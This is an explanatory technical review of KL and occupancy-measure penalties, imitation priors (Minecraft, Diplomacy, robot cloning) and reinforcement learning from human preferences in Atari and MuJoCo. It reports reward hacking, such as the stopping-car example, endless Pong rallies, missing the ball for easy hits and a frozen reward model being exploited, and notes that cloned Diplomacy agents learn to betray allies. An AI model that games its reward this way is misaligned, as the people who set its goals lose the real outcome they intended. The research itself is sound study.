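A policy can stay close to a safe driver in every decision and still end up in a state the safe driver almost never reaches. Suppose a self-driving car decides once a second whether to keep going or stop, and never restarts after stopping. The reference driver stops with a probability of one in 100,000 each second, and training raises this to one in 1,000. Over an hour, the chance that the car ends up stationary rises from 3.5% to 97%, and the share of the hour it spends stationary rises from 1.8% to 73%. But the KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.0036 nats per second while the car is moving and zero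 once it has stopped, which averages 0.001 nats per second over the hour.

The total is 3.5 nats, so the event-probability bound still holds. But the penalty stops growing once the car has stopped, while the extra reward accumulates over the hour, much as it did for the silent teacher. If being stationary raises the proxy reward by 0.01 points per second, the agent gains about 26 points and has a penalty of 3.5 at β = 1.

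A larger β would discourage this, but it would discourage harmless changes just as much. A policy could also diverge by 0.001 nats per second by making slightly different steering corrections that soon cancel out, without ending up anywhere unusual.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar drift in a simulation of insulin treatment. The proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the agent tended to give slightly less than the reference controller did. Each dose looked close to the reference, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

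### Penalising occupancy measures

To fix this, they penalise differences in occupancy measures, which record where a policy spends its time. In the stopping example, the KL divergence between the two policies' shares of time spent moving and stationary is 2.4 nats, while the average KL divergence between their actions is 0.001 nats. The chi-squared divergence between the shares of time is 29.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much true reward a policy gains over the reference. It requires a proxy whose correlation r with the true reward, over what the reference policy does, is positive. It also requires that the new policy do nothing the reference never does. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, the bound is

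true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. If r = 0.8, χ² = 4 and the proxy rises by 1.5 standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least 0.375. With a divergence of 29, as for the stopped car, the proxy would have to rise by more than 3.2 standard deviations before the bound became positive. The reference policy itself has no gain and no divergence, so a policy that maximises the bound can't have a lower true reward than the reference.

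Penalties on actions carry no such guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for a wide family of these penalties, at any strength, there is an environment in which a policy improves its penalised score while its true reward falls. In their construction, which resembles the stopping car, the policy doubles a small chance of moving into a permanently worse state. This is a worst case. The occupancy bound is also limited, because it sometimes never rises above zero even though a better policy exists.

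A policy's occupancy measure has no simple formula, so the algorithm estimates the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures. It runs both policies in the environment and trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell their states and actions apart. The discriminator's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio. The algorithm subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward, updates the policy with PPO, and repeats.

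Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on traffic, insulin treatment, pandemic lockdowns and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the tomato grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, using the best type and strength of each penalty.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
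|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty beat the action penalty by a large margin everywhere except in traffic. In the insulin and pandemic simulations, the action penalties barely improved on the reference. The insulin result is the clearest evidence about an agent without a human-like prior, because the insulin reference imitated an engineered controller. The traffic reference imitated a model of human driving, and the pandemic reference drew partly on what real governments did.

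These are best-case figures, because choosing the best strength required knowing the true reward. For insulin, the winning penalty beat the reference at strengths from 0.005 to 0.025, but did worse at 0.0025 and 0.05. The type of occupancy measure also matters. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, hardly better than the reference, perhaps because it leaves out the actions. The pandemic agent scored far below one trained on the true reward, so an agent near a poor reference may inherit much of its poor performance. In the three more realistic simulations, the policy also started from the reference, so they don't show how the penalty would affect an agent that started from random weights.

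The two penalties are equivalent for chatbots in the usual setup, because an answer does not affect the next prompt. With KL divergence, they are equivalent even if each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ as language models use tools and hold longer conversations.

### Overconfident references fitted to demonstrations

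Where no controller exists, a developer can fit a reference to a small set of demonstrations. Rudner and colleagues found that this can make learning worse. The usual reference is a neural network that takes in a state and gives a bell curve over actions, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². If the new policy's mean is μ, the divergence includes the term

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

Near the demonstrations, the reference network's mean and variance are both reasonable. Further away, where the network has no data, the variance should be large but instead shrinks towards zero. If the agent's mean differs from the reference's by 0.5, cutting the reference's variance from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the part of the KL penalty due to that difference from 12.5 to 125 nats. The agent is then under strong pressure to copy the reference where no data supports the reference's predictions.

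Rudner and colleagues tested the effect by keeping a reference's mean fixed and changing only its variance. As the variance fell, the gradients grew enormously and the agent's performance stalled or collapsed. They then compared different variance estimates, again with the same mean, on a task in which a simulated hand opens a door. Success rates were at most 20% with references based on neural networks and nearly 100% with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data.

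Setting a minimum variance didn't solve the problem, because all the unsuccessful references already had a minimum of about 0.01. A minimum keeps the penalty finite, but the agent still needs a reference with higher variance in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. Cohen and colleagues worried about the opposite error, an imitator that assigns too much probability to actions its demonstrators would never take.

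Better uncertainty estimates make the penalty reflect the reference more accurately, but they don't improve the reference itself. KL divergence depends on the probabilities of actions, not on what the actions do. If we swap "brake" and "accelerate" in both a driving controller and the policy trained against it, the divergence stays the same, even though both now drive through red lights instead of stopping. Any human values in such an agent have to come from its reward, its starting weights or whatever people put into the reference.

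## Imitation priors for agents that play games and control robots

An imitation prior can come from text or from any other record of what people did in each situation, such as the moves of a board game, a player's keystrokes or the motions of a robot arm that someone steers by remote control. In behaviour cloning, researchers train a network to predict the person's next action, much as a language model predicts the next token. The resulting policy can be the starting point for reinforcement learning, the reference for a KL penalty, or both.

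### Inferring actions from video

Most recordings of people leave out the actions. For example, the web has a huge number of videos of people playing Minecraft, a game about digging up materials and crafting them into tools, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a separate network to fill in the missing keystrokes.

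Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play Minecraft while software logged their keys and mouse movements. On 1,962 hours of this play they trained an inverse dynamics model, which infers the player's action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. If the inventory is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player almost certainly pressed E. A policy has a harder task, because it must infer what the player intends from past frames alone. The inverse dynamics model identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly in recordings not used for training, and it needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy. Baker and colleagues used it to label 70,000 hours of online video, then cloned a policy with 500 million parameters from the labels. They estimate that 100 hours of contractor play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough for most of their results.

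Cloning also copies habits that developers don't want. Minecraft players press nothing 35% of the time, perhaps because they are waiting for something to finish or have stepped away. Early clones were often idle more than 95% of the time, so the researchers deleted idle frames from the data.

The form of the network also matters. Suppose that in some situation half the players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A network that decides on each key independently gives each of the four keys a probability of 50%, so it produces one of the two human combinations only one time in eight and otherwise does something none of the players did. Baker and colleagues reduced this problem by having the network choose whole combinations of keys.

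### Minecraft with a human prior

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world, a task that usually takes proficient players more than 20 minutes. The agent earned rewards for each item along the way, from logs to diamonds, and acted 20 times a second with a mouse and keyboard. Collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so a policy that attacks at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

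The training loss included a KL term that tied the agent to the frozen pretrained policy:

ρ × KL(π_pretrained ‖ π)

This KL term replaced the usual entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a penalty for diverging from a uniform reference. When the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, an entropy bonus pushes it towards random key presses, while the KL term pushes it towards what a human player would probably do.

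The pretrained policy comes first in this divergence, the reverse of the order in RLHF. Suppose the pretrained policy uses a furnace 1% of the time in some situation, and training cuts that to one in a million. The divergence is 0.082 nats in the Minecraft order and 0.010 nats in the RLHF order. If training cuts the probability to zero, the divergence becomes infinite in the Minecraft order but stays at 0.010 nats in the RLHF order. The Minecraft version therefore protects rare skills that the agent may need later much more strongly.

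| Starting policy | Regularizer | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Entropy bonus | Occasional sticks, no reliable supply of logs |
| Cloned from all the videos | KL term | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Cloned, then fine-tuned on early-game videos | KL term | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Cloned, then fine-tuned on early-game videos | None | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

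The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. People given the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes and found diamonds in 15%. They made the diamond pickaxe in 12% of episodes, far more often than the agent did. The agent that started with random weights got almost no reward, even though people had chosen the rewarded items by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe.

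The run without a KL term stalled after about 100,000 episodes, having learned to make only the four items that its starting policy could already make. Baker and colleagues think the agent forgot later skills while practising the early ones. By contrast, the language and robot models that Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned kept most of their abilities without any penalty. The Minecraft run without a KL term also used a much lower learning rate, the best of five tried, because at the normal rate the agent didn't even learn to collect logs. Baker and colleagues suspect that the KL term also prevents overly large updates early in training. With one run per setting, the experiment can't separate that benefit from the preservation of human skills.

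Baker and colleagues also weakened the KL term during training so that the agent could eventually differ from people as much as the reward required. The term's coefficient ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 updates, to about 0.027.

### Diamonds without human recordings

About seven months later, an agent called DreamerV3 reliably collected diamonds starting from random weights, with no human recordings and no prepared sequence of easier tasks. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained a world model on the agent's own experience, and the agent practised inside it on imagined sequences of 16 steps. A small entropy bonus encouraged exploration. The other algorithms in their comparison got no further than an iron pickaxe.

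The two projects aren't a controlled comparison of learning with and without human recordings, which helped the OpenAI agent with a hard search problem, because DreamerV3 solved a somewhat easier version of that problem. DreamerV3 had simpler controls, including single commands for crafting, while the OpenAI agent had to drag items around a menu with a mouse. Blocks also broke faster for DreamerV3 than for a normal player. Its result still shows that an agent can learn a long sequence of skills in Minecraft without imitating anyone.

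Neither project measured how closely the trained agent's behaviour resembled a person's. There was no reason to expect DreamerV3 to act like a person except where the game and its rewards required it. If two routes to a diamond are equally quick and one goes through another player's house, DreamerV3's objective doesn't favour the route that avoids the house. A cloned policy might avoid the house if the players in its videos usually did, but only until it was rewarded during training for going through it.

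Hafner returned to human data in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), which trained an agent to get diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, without playing the game during training. The researchers had robots in mind, since letting a robot practise with a half-trained policy can be dangerous. Their agent, Dreamer 4, first cloned the recorded actions, then improved through reinforcement learning inside a world model. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.3 kept it near a frozen copy of the cloned policy. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds from recordings alone, and it used a hundredth of the data that OpenAI had used.

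This time the KL divergence took its arguments in the same order as in RLHF, so the agent was penalized heavily for actions that people rarely took. That suits an agent that can't test its actions in the real game, because a world model trained on human play has few examples of what follows from those actions.

### Diplomacy and human conventions

Any method that produces a diamond in Minecraft is as good as another, but whether a move works in the board game Diplomacy depends on what the other players expect. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War, writing their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. Players need help from rivals, whose armies can support their attacks. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

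Chess and Go have two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected result against any opponent, so an agent that gets close to one through self-play doesn't need to know how people play. Diplomacy has seven players, and an equilibrium strategy gives no such guarantee there. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent by self-play without human data. The agent was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full game they found evidence that its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games.

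For example, suppose two allies each choose to attack north or south, and each gets 1 point if their choices match. People choose north 90% of the time. Self-play rewards both conventions equally, so two copies of an agent can learn to attack south every time. They would score perfectly together, but either copy would match a human ally only 10% of the time.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. In their algorithm, piKL, each player i maximises expected score minus a penalty for leaving a policy τ cloned from human games:

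u_i(π) − λ × KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy is

π_i(a) ∝ τ_i(a) × exp( u_i(a)/λ )

where u_i(a) is the expected score from action a. This is the RLHF optimum again, with λ in place of β and a value computed by search in place of a reward model's score. The difference is that each action's value depends on what the other players do, and they are reweighting their own human priors at the same time. The algorithm therefore updates all the players repeatedly until their average behaviour settles.

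In the two-ally example with λ = 0.5, the only stable outcome is for both agents to attack north about 98% of the time, and an agent that does this would match a human ally 89% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the human prior is too weak to rule out the other convention, so it is also stable for both agents to attack south nearly all the time.

Jacob and colleagues found that piKL predicted human moves in Diplomacy as well as a cloned policy did, while playing much better. In chess and Go, search with a KL penalty predicted strong players' moves better than pure imitation did, and it also won more often. Self-play had already produced programs that were stronger than any person at those two games, so the human prior is mainly useful there for playing like a human.

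Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined a version of piKL with self-play training in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agent, Diplodocus, uses a range of λ values. It learns to respond well to simulated players with a high λ, which stay close to human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating, which estimates playing strength from results.

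The tournament is good evidence that a human prior can help an agent work with people whose habits it can't change, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent would treat them well. Diplomacy players betray their allies when they can gain from it, and a policy cloned from their games learns to do the same.

### What narrow demonstrations do to robots

Robot demonstrations are much scarcer than Minecraft videos, since someone usually has to steer the arm through each one. Suppose an operator picks up a mug by the rim 10% of the time and by the handle otherwise. The rim grip has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten demonstrations. If it doesn't appear, a clone that copies the observed frequencies never tries it, and reinforcement learning that only reweights the clone's actions can't discover it, even if it works better.

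Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, treat this as a failure to account for uncertainty. Their method averages over all the ways the demonstrator might behave, given the data. If there are A possible actions, and the demonstrator took a particular one k times out of n, that action gets a probability of

(k + 1) / (n + A)

With four possible grasps, the policy gives a grasp that never appeared in the demonstrations a probability of about 7% after ten demonstrations and 0.1% after a thousand. It therefore varies its actions in situations where it has few demonstrations and imitates closely where it has many. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would also make the robot sometimes try the missing grasp, but it would disrupt actions that the robot had already learned well.

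*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses the same formula for a cloned policy, then adds a KL penalty for deviating from that policy. Under simplified assumptions, including a nearly optimal demonstrator, doubling the number of demonstrations halves the paper's bound on the number of practice episodes. The same holds when the reward comes from human preferences.

Real robots' motions are continuous, so they can't be counted this way. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train many networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations and add noise to the training actions where the networks disagree. They tested the resulting policies on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. Each policy made 2,000 practice attempts per task, and they used these attempts to train a network to estimate how likely an action was to lead to success. The robot then sampled several actions at each step and took the one with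 the highest estimate.

| Pretraining method | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cloning | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with uniform noise | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| Posterior behavioral cloning | 23.5% | 63.4% |

Before practice, the policies had almost equal success rates, so a cloned policy's success rate poorly predicts how much reinforcement learning can improve it. A real robot arm trained on ten demonstrations of putting toy corn in a pot showed a similar gap. After 100 practice attempts, the standard clone improved from 3 successes in 20 to 5, while the posterior clone improved from 7 to 13.

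On one simulated lifting task, the broader policy helped by giving the robot more actions to choose from after practice, not by exploring better. Wagenmaker and colleagues varied which policy gathered practice data and which proposed actions afterwards. With standard cloning in both roles, the robot succeeded 68.1% of the time. Using the broader policy only to propose actions raised this to 82.7%, but using it only to gather data lowered it to 29.4%.

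In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to pretrain the network that estimates an action's value. When fine-tuning started from the same cloned policy, pretraining this network on the demonstrations gave little or no benefit over random weights. The pretrained network had learned to estimate how well the cloned policy would do, but fine-tuning needs estimates for the improved policy. Using practice data pooled from several cloned policies worked better, with an average gain of 26% over ordinary pretraining. Each policy alone produced a narrow range of actions, even though all had learned from the same kind of data.

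### Borrowing actions from other situations

Adding a little noise around familiar actions doesn't help much when the task is new. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, instead add noise to the policy's inputs, such as camera images or the goal position, which they call context-smoothed pretraining. With no noise, the policy does what people did in the current situation. With some noise, similar situations become hard to tell apart, and the policy draws on actions from all of them. With maximum noise, it samples from everything people did in the dataset, regardless of the situation. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, sets the noise level at each step.

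In one real-world task, a robot had to put a sausage in a pot, but its pretrained policy reached for a carrot almost every time. The trained system used a lot of noise at first, which let it reach for the sausage, and less after grasping it, because the pretrained policy could already put things in the pot. Across three such tasks, the method reached nearly perfect success within an hour of practice, while a method limited to the pretrained policy's usual actions learned none of them.

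In simulation, when a robot had to pick up a cube from positions outside its training data, standard and posterior cloning never succeeded before reinforcement learning, however many attempts Hong and colleagues allowed. Their own method eventually succeeded almost every time.

Hong and colleagues warn that borrowing actions can be unsafe, and say that the method needs a safety filter or a world model before anyone can rely on it. The agent may borrow an action that a person took in one situation but that no person would take in the current one. For example, swinging an arm quickly across a table is harmless when the table is empty but dangerous when someone's hand is in the way.

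### Bodies and controls that people don't share

All these priors depend on a person having used the same controls as the agent, or controls similar enough to translate. The Minecraft method worked because the players in the videos and the agent both used a keyboard and mouse. A robot arm can learn from an operator's commands, but only at the speed and precision the operator can manage by remote control. Video of someone's hands doesn't contain motor commands for a two-fingered gripper.

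Some machines, such as the simulated four-legged robot in DreamerV3's test environments, have no human equivalent, so there are no human leg movements to clone. Reward learning remains possible because a person could still judge which of two gaits looks better. Video can also help. Dreamer 4 learned most of its knowledge of Minecraft from video without action labels, and needed only a small amount of labelled play to connect actions with their effects. A four-legged robot could similarly learn from video how doors open and cups fall, but it would still have no human policy to start from or stay close to.

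## Training agents from scratch on human preferences in Atari and simulated robotics

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's comparisons of short video clips to train agents that started from random weights and saw no demonstrations. The agents never received the game or task score, so they had to learn the goal from the comparisons.

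### How the agent and the reward model train together

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to collect more of the reward predicted by a reward model. In the second, people watch pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better clip, call the two a tie or say they can't tell. The third keeps refitting the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

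The reward model scores each step, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. The two sums go into the Bradley-Terry formula with one adjustment. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because anyone can press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. This reduces the effect of a single mistake. If the model scores one clip ten points higher and the labeller picks the other, the adjusted loss is 3, compared with an ordinary loss of 10.

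The method trains three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averages their normalised scores. To choose which clips people compare, the software draws ten times as many pairs as they will judge, then shows them the pairs on which the three models disagree most.

The simulated robots learned with TRPO and the Atari agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a second network to estimate future reward and makes actions more likely when they turn out better than that estimate. Both algorithms had an entropy bonus, but nothing in either objective tied the agent to human behaviour.

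The reward models started from random weights too, so neither network contained anything learned from human text. Christiano and colleagues also removed subtler hints. They blanked out the on-screen score, and they kept episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because such an ending would have given the agent information about its task.

The contractors received instructions for comparing the clips. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by its height. These instructions were close to the hidden reward function, so most of the experiments tested whether the agent could learn a goal that someone had already written down from comparisons alone.

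### Simulated robots

The eight robotics tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and ranged from balancing a pole to moving a four-legged body called Ant. Christiano and colleagues used the true reward to measure the results and to produce synthetic labels, for which a program always picked the clip with the higher reward. They compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones.

With 700 synthetic labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. With 1,400, they slightly outperformed those agents, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they did significantly better. The human labellers on Ant had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The hand-written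 reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it helped less.

The results with human labels come from one run per task, compared with five for the synthetic labels, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the eight tasks. Training on a learned reward was also less stable than training on the true reward.

### Atari games

The human-labelled runs on seven Atari games used 5,500 comparisons. With only 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to the performance of reinforcement learning on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert, they learned more slowly but eventually came close to that performance. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but did not match it. Real labels usually did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse.

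In Enduro, a driving game in which the player scores by overtaking, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true score. An agent that steers at random hardly ever passes a car, so A2C learned little from the true score, and synthetic labels based on that score were no better. People, however, tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing, which partly made up for the agent's poor coverage. Labellers could not help in this way in Foster and colleagues' worst case, which has a single hidden good answer.

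In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent with human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) said that the method failed to work at all in games like Qbert and Breakout. Christiano and colleagues, however, reported that agents with synthetic labels reached scores of 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

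### The backflip

A backflip is a better test of whether people can convey a goal that nobody has written down. Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, with 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a backflip they thought was much less elegant.

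If the backflip followed the same schedule as the other robotics tasks, about 225 of the 900 comparisons were between clips of a robot moving at random. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how closely a randomly moving Hopper resembled a video of a backflip, and many of the clips got a 1. Comparisons help here because they can still separate two clips that would both get the lowest rating, for instance if one robot tips backwards a little further than the other.

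Christiano and colleagues taught two more behaviours in the same way. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them after about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it. No score exists for any of these behaviours, so the evidence is a set of videos, judged by the same researchers who had supplied the labels.

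At least one person outside the original team got the method to work. The repository for the reproduction, *learning from human preferences*, lists a Pong agent trained on synthetic preferences and an Enduro agent that learned from human ones to stay alongside other cars. Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) reports that the work took eight months of spare time and about $850 of computing. A mistake in how the code normalised rewards and pixel data took up a couple of those months. It was hard to find because the reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout. Settings that had worked once on the simplest task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, turned out to succeed in only one run out of three.

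### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels. In the most revealing test, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, while the agent still behaved almost at random, and the resulting agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

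An untrained Pong agent misses most balls, so its clips presumably show many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model fitted to those clips can learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. If it assigns −1 to a lost point and 0 to a won one, an endless rally earns as much reward as a victory. As the agent improves, it spends its time in situations that the early clips and their labels don't cover. Leike and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, and say that the reward model can overestimate the reward in situations for which it has had no feedback.

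Choosing the clips on which the ensemble disagreed most mattered less, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Clip length mattered a lot on the robotics tasks, where single frames would have needed many more comparisons to give the same results. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, and people needed a moment to understand even a short clip. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this initial delay no longer took up most of the time spent judging.

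They also trained the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip instead of learning from comparisons. On the robotics tasks, these more detailed labels gave much worse results than comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better.

### Adding demonstrations

Agents trained only on preferences fail at some Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get through a long series of jumps and ladders before scoring any points. Two clips of a failing agent usually both show no points, so a synthetic labeller marks them as a tie, and even thousands of ties provide very little information for training the reward model.

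Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, gave the agent a small imitation prior. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games, and the agent learned to imitate these before training on a learned reward. Its network estimated the future reward of each action. Throughout training, a separate term in the loss kept the estimate for the expert's action above those for the alternatives in the situations that the recordings covered. This term partly served the purpose of a KL penalty, but only in those situations.

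The scores below come from experiments with synthetic labels. Each run in which the agent learned from preferences used 6,800 of them. For agents with demonstrations, the software generated extra comparisons between a clip from the expert and one from the agent's early play, and always labelled the expert's clip as better.

| Game | Expert's average | Preferences only | Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations and true score |
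|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
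| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat an agent with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically one episode, was enough for a significant improvement. In Enduro the demonstrations hurt performance, because the expert played rather badly and the imitation term in the loss kept the agent close to that play. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed this term, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

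Adding preferences also improved on imitation a lot. The combination beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six of the nine games it did so no matter how few labels the agent had. In Private Eye, preference training made the imitating agent much worse unless the training data included the automatic comparisons with the expert's clips.

The choice of learning algorithm could matter as much as the demonstrations did. Christiano and colleagues' policy-gradient agent, which had no demonstrations, scored 13,000 in Qbert with 5,500 labels. Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored only slightly more with demonstrations and more labels. In Enduro, however, the policy-gradient agent scored 0 and Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored 1,600. An agent's failure to learn one of these games from preferences may therefore be weak evidence about the preferences.

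Ibarz and colleagues also tried starting the reward model with layers from a network already trained on small photographs. This helped slightly in a few games. Photographs of animals and vehicles carry little information about what people want from a game, so this pretraining is a weak stand-in for the pretraining behind a language model's reward model.

### When people shape the reward

Partial credit from human labellers had helped the agent learn Enduro in 2017, but it caused problems for Ibarz and colleagues. Human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character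 died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which trapped it in repetitive, pointless movements.

Simple mistakes were a smaller problem. The labellers were wrong on 5% to 10% of comparisons, and when Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, performance fell much only in Montezuma's Revenge.

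A synthetic label doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other. The Bradley-Terry model estimates this from how often people choose each clip, but a program that always picks the higher score gives the same answer for 11 points against 10 as for 100 against 10. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include clips with scores in between. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to bring its submarine up with the rescued divers, partly because the comparisons didn't show how much more that was worth than shooting fish.

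One NIPS reviewer of the paper worried in 2018 that the scripted labeller was helping the agent to reconstruct the game's own score, which would undercut the claim to learn without a reward. Scripted labellers are still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses one to test a reward model of the 2017 type on four of the same kinds of simulated body, although it adds noise to imitate human mistakes. The gap between human and scripted labels can be small in more recent comparisons. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents averaged 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with scripted ones, but they learned from fixed datasets rather than from their own trial and error.

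### A frozen reward model and a new agent

If a reward model accurately represents what people want, a second agent should be able to learn from it without further labels. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from their most successful run on each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. One might expect the new agent to learn faster, since it had a finished reward model from the start.

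An agent trained on a fixed, already trained reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed, because the agent found behaviour to which the reward model gave too much reward. Human error can't explain the result, because the reward models were trained on synthetic labels that contained no mistakes.

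Part of the explanation is that comparisons of whole clips leave the timing of a reward vague. Suppose a clip shows the character walking up to a key and taking it. A reward model that gives 1 point for the pickup gives this clip the same total as one that gives 0.1 points for each of the ten steps before it. Under the second model, an agent can collect reward indefinitely by walking up to the key, backing away and returning. In ordinary training, the labeller would soon see new clips of this behaviour and prefer other clips to them. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model, though scores also dipped temporarily in some ordinary runs.

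The original reward model worked for the first agent partly because new labels kept correcting it in the situations that agent reached. A new agent plays the game differently and can run into errors that the first agent never exposed. Later researchers have repeated this kind of retraining test more systematically.

### What the labellers could see

Someone unfamiliar with these tasks could judge them from a clip of under two seconds because nearly everything that mattered was visible. Christiano and colleagues changed the tasks where it wasn't. The standard MuJoCo rewards include a penalty for using large forces at the joints, which they removed because people can't see those forces in a video. For the same reason, labellers would not have marked down a physical robot for wearing out its motors.

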